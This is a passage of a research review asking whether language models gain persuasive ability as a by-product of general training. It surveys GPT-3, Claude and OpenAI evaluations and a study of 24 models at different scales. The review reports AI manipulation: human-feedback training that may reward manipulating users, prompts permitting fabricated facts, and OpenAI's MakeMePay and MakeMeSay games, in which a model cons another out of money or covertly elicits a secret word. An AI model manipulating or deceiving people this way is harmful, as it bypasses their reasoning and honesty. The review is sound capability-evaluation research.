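# Whether language models become persuasive without being trained to persuade

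## What is being asked, and how persuasion is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Over the past few years, researchers have tested whether the models can change people's minds by having them argue for a policy, showing the argument to volunteers, and comparing the volunteers' opinions with those of people who never saw it. The arguments do shift opinions, often by several points on a scale from 0 to 100, and larger models have often shifted them more than smaller ones. Yet developers had trained most of these models to predict text and then to be useful assistants, not to persuade.

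Whether persuasiveness comes with general competence matters for an obvious precaution, which is never to reward a model for changing anyone's mind. If persuasion is a specialised skill that needs its own practice, this precaution should work. But if persuasion consists mostly of things any good assistant needs, such as clear writing, factual knowledge and some idea of what a reader will object to, a model can become persuasive without that reward. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, lean towards the second view. They suggest that persuasion is so closely related to creative writing and argumentation that removing it through training could easily make a model worse in general, but they did not test this.

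### How developers train a language model

Training means adjusting the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine a model's output. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model tries to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the parameters solely to make these predictions more accurate. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably.

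All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. In human-feedback training, the model instead writes its own answers, people indicate which ones they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Often a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and scores answers in people's place. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior nobody anticipated. Many developers now add rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs.

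*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline, from the Allen Institute for AI, in unusually complete detail. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material came next, then some training on long documents. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and training with automatically checked rewards. For the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The abilities the developers aimed for include reasoning, coding, following instructions and general chat, but they do not list persuasion.

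### What "without targeted training" can mean

The phrase has a weak reading, a stricter one and a very strict one, and a good deal turns on which is in play.

On the weak reading, "without being trained to persuade" means that nobody trained the model, or selected among its answers, to make it more persuasive. The 22 open models in the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues meet this condition, because the researchers fine-tuned them all on the same general-purpose instructions and did not try to optimise for persuasion.

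The stricter reading also rules out rewards from human approval. Such rewards might encourage persuasion even if no one specifies it as a goal, since people may give high ratings to answers that have won them over. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that human-feedback training may reward models for manipulating users. A commercial assistant trained on human feedback fails this condition, while a base model fine-tuned only by imitation roughly meets it. The match is only rough because the instruction examples in the 2024 experiment came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, so the imitating model could have picked up habits shaped by approval. Base models can also be exposed to instruction data before post-training begins, as when Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed it into earlier training.

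The very strict reading requires training data with no persuasive writing, a condition no ordinary language model meets. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large English web collection by kind of text, using labels from an automatic classifier. About 421 billion tokens were labelled as advertisements and commercial sites and about 416 billion as opinionated writing, including sermons, compared with 404 billion as news. (These counts can overlap because one document can carry several labels.) Persuasive writing also remains after the data are cleaned. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) classified an already filtered web corpus, and its categories still include political campaigns and activism, editorials, press releases, product promotions and user reviews.

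Developers could try to filter persuasive text out of the training data, but results from Myntti and colleagues suggest that the effect on a model's general ability would depend on the kind of text removed. They trained small models on one kind of text each. The model trained on advertising was among the weaker ones on standard tests, while the model trained on opinion came fourth of the twelve. Dropping adverts might therefore do little harm, but dropping opinion pieces would remove useful material. The tests covered science questions and everyday reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how such filtering would affect persuasion.

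Pretraining rewards a model for producing the sort of line a good editorialist would write, because the model has to do that to predict the next line of a good editorial. But the training score doesn't depend on whether the editorial changed any reader's mind.

### Two senses of "emerge"

Researchers often call abilities like this emergent, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses it for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", in other words a by-product. Its example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could pick up a task from a description in its input, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so.

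Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, use "emergent" more narrowly, for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and performance jumped in the 13-billion-parameter version.

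Researchers disagree about how real such jumps are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relays a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps can come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a jump when only fully correct answers count. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument but thought it an incomplete explanation, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the question as open.

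For persuasion, the relevant sense of "emergent" is that a skill arises as a by-product of training for something else. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experiments, calls persuasion an emergent capability, and this is the natural way to read the term there. A by-product skill can still grow smoothly with model size, so smooth growth is not evidence that somebody trained for it.

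### Skill, propensity and incentive

A furniture salesperson's skill is how many undecided customers buy after she makes a pitch. Her propensity is how often she pitches, rather than just helping people find things. Her incentive is the commission. If the owner abolishes the commission, the incentive disappears immediately and she will probably start to pitch less often, but she will still sell as well as before when the owner asks her to clear the old sofas.

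A model has an incentive to persuade if persuading raises its expected reward. Leaving persuasion out of the training objective means never offering that incentive, which may lower the model's propensity to persuade. Whether it also lowers the model's skill at persuading depends on where the skill came from. A user can still ask the model to persuade, for example by typing "write something to convince my neighbours".

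Nearly all the experiments measure skill at persuasion. Noels and colleagues included a study in their survey only if a model had generated text with the intention to persuade, and in practice that intention usually comes from the researchers' instructions. The prompts in the 2024 experiment, for example, instructed each model to write a persuasive argument for a given position. Such results don't show what a model does when nobody asks it to persuade, and we can't safely infer that from its skill. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, counted how often a model used manipulative tactics and separately measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour shifted. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the size of the shift.

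### Computing a persuasive effect

The basic design is a randomised experiment. In an invented example, 2,000 volunteers take part. Researchers randomly assign half of them to talk with a model that argues for charging drivers to enter the city centre. The other half, the control group, have no such conversation. Everyone rates their agreement with the charge from 0 to 100 at the start and end of the experiment.

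| Group | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 49 | 58 |
| Control | 49 | 50 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' means afterwards, which is 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points. The conversation group rose by 9 points, but the control group also rose by 1 point without any persuasion. This can happen because people answer a little differently the second time or see the news in between. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the difference at the end is due to the conversation, apart from chance variation.

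Opinions on a contested policy vary widely, which makes it hard to compare models precisely. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 8-point effect above comes with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.4 to 10.6. That is precise enough to show that the model persuades, but not to distinguish it from one with a 9-point effect. Estimating the difference between two models to within a point either way would take about 7,000 people per model. Researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for what they already know about each participant, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2024 with party, ideology and political knowledge. Even so, experiments that compare many models need samples in the tens of thousands.

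An effect of 8 points is also an average, not the share of people who switched sides. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, or a fifth of them might have moved by 40 while the rest did not move. If a method raises an effect from 8 points to 12, it adds 4 points, but a headline writer could truthfully call it 50% more persuasive.

Comparisons across experiments need the most care. Bengio and colleagues tabulate a fall of 16.5 percentage points in belief in conspiracy theories, a rise of 17 points on trivia questions and a rise of 40 points in the rate of errors people made on a task that a model was sabotaging. The three figures measure different things, so ranking them would be a mistake.

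### Reading a logarithmic relation

To compare models of different sizes, researchers plot the persuasive effect against scale, and they usually fit a logarithmic relation:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(scale)

Here b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in scale adds. If b is 2 and a model with 1 billion parameters has an effect of 4 points, then a model with 10 billion has an effect of 6, one with 100 billion has 8, and one with a trillion has 10. Going from 4 to 6 points takes 9 billion extra parameters, while going from 8 to 10 takes 900 billion. Doubling the size adds only about 0.6 points. The effect forms a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis goes up in multiples of ten, and a curve that flattens early on an ordinary axis.

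The 2024 study reports b per unit of the natural logarithm. Multiplying its published slope of 1.26 by about 2.3 converts it to roughly 2.9 points per tenfold increase.

Studies also measure scale differently. The 2024 study counted parameters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used pretraining computation, which for its open models is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The two measures can rank models differently. By the 2025 figures, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about twice as much computation as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model, because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens rather than 4 trillion.

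A model can become more capable without becoming larger. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. Evidence that persuasion rises with scale is therefore only indirect evidence that it rises with general capability.

### Persuasion and manipulation

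Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as influencing them with honest and rational arguments. They note that researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, and they count it as a harm even when it fails to change anyone's mind.

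Most of the experiments measure how far opinion moved without judging the means used to move it. In the invented example, an 8-point shift would count the same whether it was won with accurate traffic figures or made-up ones. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a partial exception, since they also checked the accuracy of what the models told people. That check can detect a fabricated statistic, but not an accurate one chosen to frighten people.

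## Early tests: GPT-3, the first Claude models and OpenAI's own evaluations

GPT-3 is far behind current models, but it is still useful evidence because researchers tested a version that had only been pretrained. If that version could persuade people, the ability cannot have come from rewards for persuading or pleasing them.

### GPT-3 and propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, ran the test on 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They started from six real articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert propaganda campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, and three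 propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style. They kept three outputs per topic and discarded outputs only for being too long or too short.

Participants first rated the main claims of four of the articles without reading anything about them, which supplied the control figures. They then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims. The share who agreed with the claim was 24.4% without an article, 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, and the original propaganda raised it by 23. Both figures are changes in the share of people who agreed, not average shifts on an agreement scale.

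Much of the gap came from two of the 18 GPT-3 articles, which never made the intended claim. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the originals. Cleaning up the prompt had a similar effect (46.4%). Combining the cleaner prompt with the best of the three outputs on each topic produced the highest figure, 52.7%. This overstates the model's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best outputs using the same survey answers they then averaged, and the highest of three scores is partly luck.

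They used davinci, OpenAI's name for the version of GPT-3 that had only been pretrained. Versions with further training had names like text-davinci-002. The prompting method is also consistent with a base model. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes it as few-shot prompting, which means giving a model examples to continue instead of instructions.

So a model that had never been rewarded for winning human approval or changing minds produced text that nearly doubled agreement. But the prompt gave it three pieces of propaganda to imitate and the point to make, and most of the claims were obscure factual ones. A reader who has never thought about Saudi funding for the wall may agree that it happened because they read it in what looks like a news report. The experiment is good evidence that a model with only pretraining can write text that gets people to believe a claim, and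 weaker evidence that it can argue people out of a position they already hold. The benchmark also wasn't very demanding, since only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy.

### GPT-3 and policy arguments

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of changing people's views on policy. They ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated the policy again. The control group read something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing. In the first two experiments, another group read messages by ordinary people recruited online, who competed for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive one.

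The effects below are average differences in support from the control group, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Policy | Model version | Participants | Model's messages | Lay writers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | text-davinci-002 | 1,203 | 3.62 | 3.36 |
| Assault weapons ban | text-davinci-003 | 2,016 | 1.81 | 2.35 |
| One of four others, including a carbon tax | text-davinci-003 | 1,610 | 3.15 | not tested |

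The effects are small, though Bai and colleagues point out that human political messages usually have small effects too. They found no significant difference between the model and the lay writers. On the smoking ban, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.6 points in the humans' favour to 2.1 points in the model's, which is wide compared with effects of three or four points. A Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by more than 20 to 1 in both experiments.

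Readers almost never guessed that a machine had written the messages. They rated the writer of a model's message as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human writers. A competent briefing note has similar qualities, so these ratings are roughly what one would expect if persuasion draws on general writing skill. The researchers also found some statistical signs that these impressions helped change readers' opinions, but they warn that this kind of analysis is poor at establishing causes.

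Neither version was a base model. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 by imitation, partly on answers that people wrote and partly on model answers that people had rated highly. It went further with text-davinci-003 and trained it against a reward model. The stricter reading of "without targeted training" rules out rewards from human approval, so text-davinci-002 is a borderline case and text-davinci-003 doesn't qualify. Comparing the two experiments doesn't show what the approval reward added, because the policy changed along with the model, and an assault weapons ban is a much more polarised subject than a smoking ban.

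### Five Claude models

Neither GPT-3 paper could show whether persuasiveness grows as models improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this question in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024. It compared five of its own models in two size classes: compact models (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and larger "frontier" models (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus).

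The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected opinions to be soft, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. With a supporting and an opposing claim for each, they had 56 claims. Every model wrote arguments of about 250 words for every claim, under four prompts:

- make a compelling case to someone undecided, sceptical or opposed
- play an expert persuader who mixes appeals to emotion, logic and credibility
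- use convincing logical reasoning
- argue as convincingly as possible, with permission to invent facts and sources

For each claim, three human participants wrote arguments, competing for a bonus for the most persuasive author. In total, 3,832 people took part. Each reader rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it and rated it again. The argument's score was the change between the two ratings. Three people read each argument, and Anthropic averaged the changes across readers, claims and prompts.

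In both size classes, each generation scored higher than the one before. Of the five models, Claude 3 Opus scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. The human-written arguments scored higher than any model's, but their lead over Opus was not statistically significant. None of the human writers were experts in persuasion, so the comparison applies only to ordinary writers. It also understates what the models could do with the best prompt, because their scores were averaged over four prompts. The most persuasive prompt overall was the one that allowed fabrication.

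#### Weak points in the design

Anthropic used an unusual control condition, showing people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, rather than asking some people about the same claims twice with no argument in between. Participants barely changed their answers, which shows that they weren't just clicking at random or agreeing with whatever they had read. But someone who is certain about the freezing point of water may be unsure about space ethics, and might raise their answer because the experiment seems to invite it. Anthropic acknowledges that some participants may have felt such pressure. The absolute size of the effects is therefore uncertain, but the ranking of the models is more reliable because any such pressure should have inflated all the scores about equally.

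The scores are also noisy. Most readers moved by one point or not at all on the seven-point scale, so a standard deviation of one point for individual changes is plausible. The average of three readers would then have a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, which is more than most readers moved and makes the score for a single argument nearly useless. Scores for whole models are much more reliable because each is based on 672 ratings (56 claims, four prompts and three readers). On the same assumption, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 0.11 points, or just under 2 points on a 0–100 scale, and somewhat more if readers of the same claim tend to react alike. The error bars on Anthropic's chart show one standard error, so they are about half as wide as 95% intervals would be.

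The trend rests on only five models, two in one class and three in the other. Chance alone would put both classes in order of age one time in twelve.

#### Why generations cannot isolate scale

Even with perfect measurement, the study could not have shown what made the later models more persuasive. Anthropic summarises the result as a scaling trend in which models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable. But between Claude 1.3 and Claude 3 Opus, the company changed the training data and the post-training as well as the size, and it hasn't published the parameter counts. The later models might have been more persuasive because they were bigger, because they were trained on better text or because Anthropic had become better at training them to write answers that people like. This last possibility matters most here, since all five models are commercial assistants trained on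 preferences. A gain from that training would come from rewarding approval rather than from general competence.

Comparing models within a generation helps a little. Opus was more persuasive than Haiku, the smaller model of the same generation, and Claude 1.3 was more persuasive than Claude Instant 1.2. Size is the obvious difference within each pair, but the models may also differ in training data or post-training. Later experiments ran a cleaner test by giving many models of known size identical post-training.

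The Anthropic study shows that persuasiveness rose with general capability in a series of models whose developer reported no attempt to make them persuasive. Anthropic released the arguments and ratings, which other researchers have since used to train models to persuade.

### OpenAI's tests, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI tested its own models for persuasion because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to. The first version, a "beta" from December 2023, set out how the company would judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. It listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI reported the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests at its release.

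#### The Reddit test

The main test with human judges used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the company took existing posts, had models write replies and collected persuasive human replies for comparison. Evaluators then graded the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen model reply would be rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. It called the result a percentile, with 50 meaning that the model was as persuasive as the humans.

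The 2022 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, reached only the 38th percentile, according to Ars Technica, a technology news site. The reasoning model o1-mini, from September 2024, reached the 77th, and the full o1 model the high 80s. In January 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. A month later, OpenAI's *deep research system card* placed the company's new research agent in the same range.

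Scores rose substantially after GPT-3.5 and then levelled off. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3-mini to reason at length before answering, but they scored about the same as GPT-4o, which had no such training.

A percentile of this kind shows how often the model's reply wins but not by how much. If most replies get a 3 or a 4, a slight edge in quality can produce a very high percentile. More seriously, the graders judged how persuasive a reply seemed, and nobody checked whether it changed anyone's mind. Bai and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that the two are often correlated but that making people think better of a message doesn't necessarily shift their attitudes. The posts were already public, so a model may have seen some of the successful replies in pretraining.

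In a second test, people chose which of two short political messages they found more persuasive. The differences were slight, with o1 beating GPT-4o 53.3% of the time and the then-current GPT-4o beating o3-mini.

#### Games between models

OpenAI's other two tests used GPT-4o as the target. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. The score is how often the con artist gets a payment. In MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o working out what the word is.

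| Model | ChangeMyView percentile | MakeMePay: got a payment | MakeMeSay: won |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini before safety measures | – | 79% | 73% |
| o3-mini with safety measures | 80–90 | below 79% | 62% |
| deep research (no browsing in the games) | 80–90 | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 57% | 72% |

In January 2025 OpenAI wrote of MakeMeSay that "model intelligence appears to correlate with success on this task". The February results make this look doubtful. Deep research won only 24% of its games, a smaller share than GPT-4o, although it did well on most of OpenAI's other tests. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), also from February, describes GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's largest language model but reports that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most tests of dangerous capabilities. In the card's comparisons, however, GPT-4.5 was best at winning payments and at getting its opponent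 to say the codeword.

OpenAI's results also give little support to the idea that persuasion follows the scale of pretraining more closely than it follows reasoning ability. Before OpenAI added safety measures to o3-mini, one of its smaller models, it won as often as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had also received new post-training, which OpenAI credits with improving its grasp of nuance and making its conversation more natural, so size was again not the only change.

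Which model did better also depends on the measure. GPT-4.5 got paid more often by asking for little, typically "just $2 or $3", while deep research took more money overall, 21% of what was available. It also isn't clear that success against GPT-4o carries over to people. In its 2024 study, Anthropic tried using models in place of human raters and found that their persuasiveness scores correlated poorly with human judgments. The persuasion results in the GPT-4.5 card come only from these two games, so they involve no human targets or judges.

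The safety measures reduced o3-mini's takings in MakeMePay, and OpenAI had also trained its reasoning models to refuse political persuasion tasks. Refusals lower a model's propensity to persuade, but OpenAI also tests versions without the safety measures, on the assumption that the skill may remain.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 as "medium" risk for persuasion, the second of four levels. In the two February system cards, it also said that it was reconsidering how to assess the risk, because real influence campaigns depend not only on good writing but also on personalisation, distribution at scale and repeated exposure.

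On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. The second version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and that many of them called for society-wide solutions. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle these risks through measures including its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

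None of these reasons was that the models had turned out to be unpersuasive. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that the company was ending specific evaluations in an area where its recent models had already risen to medium risk. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the category one of the best features of the first version, and similar policies at other companies lacked it. He noted that OpenAI hadn't even moved it to its new list of research categories, which is for capabilities that fall short of the criteria but deserve further study. OpenAI said it would go on studying how persuasive its models are, but the April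 2025 framework no longer required it to test for this before a release.

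## Twenty-four models each write one message

Anthropic's comparison of Claude models couldn't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes in training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues avoided most of this problem in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* by doing the post-training themselves. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2025, is the journal version of the 2024 preprint that announced a "log scaling law" for political persuasion.

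The researchers began with 22 base models that anyone can download, from five families (Pythia, Qwen 1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon). The models range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them all on the same 10,000 examples of general instructions and answers. They removed refusals from the examples so that the models would comply when asked to argue for something, but they made no attempt to teach persuasion. They also included OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as released. These two commercial models were among the strongest available at the time.

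Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, 720 in total. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, legalising assisted suicide for terminally ill patients and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The team picked positions on which an earlier experiment had shifted opinion, so the average effect may not apply to questions on which people are harder to persuade.

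In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults were each assigned one question at random. Three-quarters of them read a message by a model, 5% read one by a human and 20% read no message. Everyone then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. Nobody gave a rating beforehand, so the study measured persuasion by comparing the ratings of people who read a message with those of people who didn't.

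### What stayed the same across models

The 22 open models did not differ in post-training, so post-training can't explain why some persuade better than others. In particular, no developer had tuned the larger models more heavily to please users. The models' sizes are also public. Models within a family mostly share an architecture and were trained on the same or similar text, and the relation between size and persuasiveness remained when the researchers accounted for differences between families.

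The choice of instruction data doesn't seem to have mattered much either. The team fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on three different instruction datasets and compared the results with Meta's chat version of the same model in a pilot with 2,325 people. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. With fewer than 600 readers per version, though, the pilot could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

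The control isn't perfect, because even within one family, models with more parameters were sometimes trained on more text. A later study by Hackenburg and colleagues lists 2.4 trillion training tokens for the smallest Qwen 1.5 models, 4 trillion for those with 7 to 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion for the one with 72 billion. This probably isn't a serious problem, because the number of training tokens predicted persuasiveness much less well than the number of parameters did.

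The two commercial models are a bigger exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic post-trained them in their own undisclosed ways and haven't published their sizes. The researchers assumed both had 300 billion parameters, which they considered a cautious lower bound, and got similar results when they assumed a trillion or more. But the main estimate pools all 24 models, so it includes some that were tuned differently.

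### The size of the effect and the slope

A message from a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards its position (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). Fourteen of the 24 models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. The mean is much higher because the two commercial models, assumed to have 300 billion each, account for about two-thirds of the 910 billion total.

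Persuasiveness rose with model size by 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count (interval 0.65 to 1.87). Doubling the parameter count therefore corresponds to a gain of about 0.87 points (1.26 × ln 2), and a tenfold increase corresponds to about 2.90 points (1.26 × ln 10).

| Increase in parameters | Natural logarithm | Added effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
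| 2.72 times | 1 | 1.26 | 0.65 to 1.87 |
| 2 times | 0.693 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 1.30 |
| 10 times | 2.303 | 2.90 | 1.50 to 4.31 |
| 100 times | 4.605 | 5.80 | 2.99 to 8.61 |

These estimates match the preprint's to the second decimal. Each tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 points, half of the average effect. That is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' description of the commercial models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. They also describe the returns as sharply diminishing, and returns per parameter do diminish, as they must on any logarithmic curve.

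The stronger wording is based on direct comparisons between particular models. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen 1.5 with 7 billion parameters, although the fitted line would put a 300-billion-parameter model 4.7 points ahead of it. Persuasiveness may level off among the largest models, or the comparisons may be too noisy to show a difference. The researchers divided the readers equally among four size classes, and the smallest class contained 14 models, so each of those models had only about 350 readers, compared with about 2,400 for each commercial model. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the gap between the small Qwen model and Claude 3 Opus has a margin of error of more than three points either way. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally persuasive. The slope is better evidence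 because it uses data from all the models.

No model was significantly more persuasive than the ten human-written messages, one per question. Earlier research had found those messages persuasive.

### Messages differ more than models

Models of the same size differ little, with a standard deviation of about one point, compared with 3.4 points for individual messages. Which message a reader happened to receive therefore mattered more than which model wrote it, and more than a tenfold difference in model size.

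The slope also varied from question to question. Its standard deviation across questions was 0.87, so on about two-thirds of questions a tenfold increase in size would probably add between 0.9 and 4.9 points. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues contrast affirmative action, where the messages had little effect and increasing model size soon stopped helping, with privatising veterans' healthcare, where the messages had much more effect and increasing size kept helping for longer. They point out that this doesn't necessarily mean scale works differently on different subjects, because the proportional gain could be about the same. For example, doubling the size might add one point where messages move people a lot and half a point where they move people a little.

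### Why the larger models did better

Larger models might persuade better because they write longer or more readable messages, use a richer vocabulary, or appeal more to emotion or morality. The researchers measured all of these and found that none of them significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. What did predict it was much more basic. They call it task completion, and they gave each message one point for each of three things:

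- It is legible, with mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar.
- It is mostly about the assigned issue.
- It mostly argues for the assigned side.

Two of the researchers independently scored 200 messages and agreed on 96.8% of their judgments. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score all 730 messages, including the ten written by people. Its agreement with the human scores was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the intended side.

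A model's score is the average over its messages, and the relation between this score and persuasion looks like a threshold. Models that averaged 2 or less had an estimated effect of zero. Persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models scored the maximum of 3.

Differences in task completion could produce the whole relation between model size and persuasion, even if no model argued better than any other. Suppose that every competent message moves readers by 8 points, whichever model wrote it, and a garbled one doesn't move them at all. A large model that always completes the task would have an average effect of 8 points, while a small model that completes it half the time would have an average effect of 4. Messages for the wrong side lower the average more than garbled ones, because they may push readers the other way. If a model argues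 for the assigned side in half of its messages and against it in the other half, its average effect could be zero, even though every message is in good English and the model scores 2.5 for task completion.

Three of the ten positions made this mistake easy because they were double negatives, such as that the United States should not deny convicted felons the right to vote. A weak model can misread that position and argue for denying them the vote. So part of larger models' measured advantage may come from understanding the instruction better, which is not what most people mean by persuasive skill.

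The researchers then put task completion and size into the same analysis, to see whether size still predicted persuasion among models that completed the task equally well. The association with size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant, while task completion still predicted persuasion.

### A by-product of competence, or nothing beyond it?

One interpretation of this result is that persuasion is a by-product of basic competence. A model with 7 billion parameters, tuned on 10,000 general examples and never rewarded for changing anyone's mind, can write a short political message about as persuasive as a human's. It seems to need only to write coherent English, stay on the subject and argue consistently for one side. If so, developers have no separate persuasive skill to leave out of training, and a model without these abilities wouldn't be much use as an assistant.

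The other, more reassuring reading is that making a competent model bigger won't make its messages more persuasive. Bocconi University, where the co-author Paul Röttger works, said in its summary that the best models had an edge because they were more likely to write a legible, on-target message, not because of "some rhetorical magic".

Both readings can be true, because the by-product reading is about where the ability comes from and the no-extra-skill reading is about whether it keeps growing. But the evidence for one is better than for the other.

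The randomised comparison shows that persuasion can arise without targeted training. People who read the models' messages ended up nearly six points closer to the assigned position than people who read nothing. The researchers had registered this analysis in advance, and it doesn't depend on the task-completion score.

The claim that scale adds nothing further depends on the task completion score. The researchers didn't preregister this part of the analysis, and they arrived at task completion after testing several explanations on the same data. Model size and task completion also rise together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, and an association that is no longer significant could still be real. Hackenburg and colleagues add that they didn't randomly assign model size or task completion. Task completion might just be correlated with another quality they didn't measure,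 such as how well a message anticipates objections.

The score is also very crude. Any message that is readable, on topic and on the right side gets a 3, whether it is dull or brilliant, so the score can't distinguish degrees of skill among competent writers, and the top models had no room left to improve. The published messages would allow a sharper test, which is to keep only those with full marks and see whether the larger models' messages still persuade more. If they do, scale brings something beyond competence.

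Even if the adjustment is right, scale still seems to have increased persuasion by making models more reliable at a simple writing task. The adjustment makes no practical difference to someone worried about a developer scaling up a model that still makes such mistakes, because the larger model persuades more people either way.

Hackenburg and colleagues worded this claim more cautiously in the journal version, and the cautious wording fits the evidence better. In the preprint, they wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. In the journal abstract, they call it a "potential mediator", meaning a step through which size may have its effect. They also dropped "log scaling law" from the title.

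### The predicted ceiling

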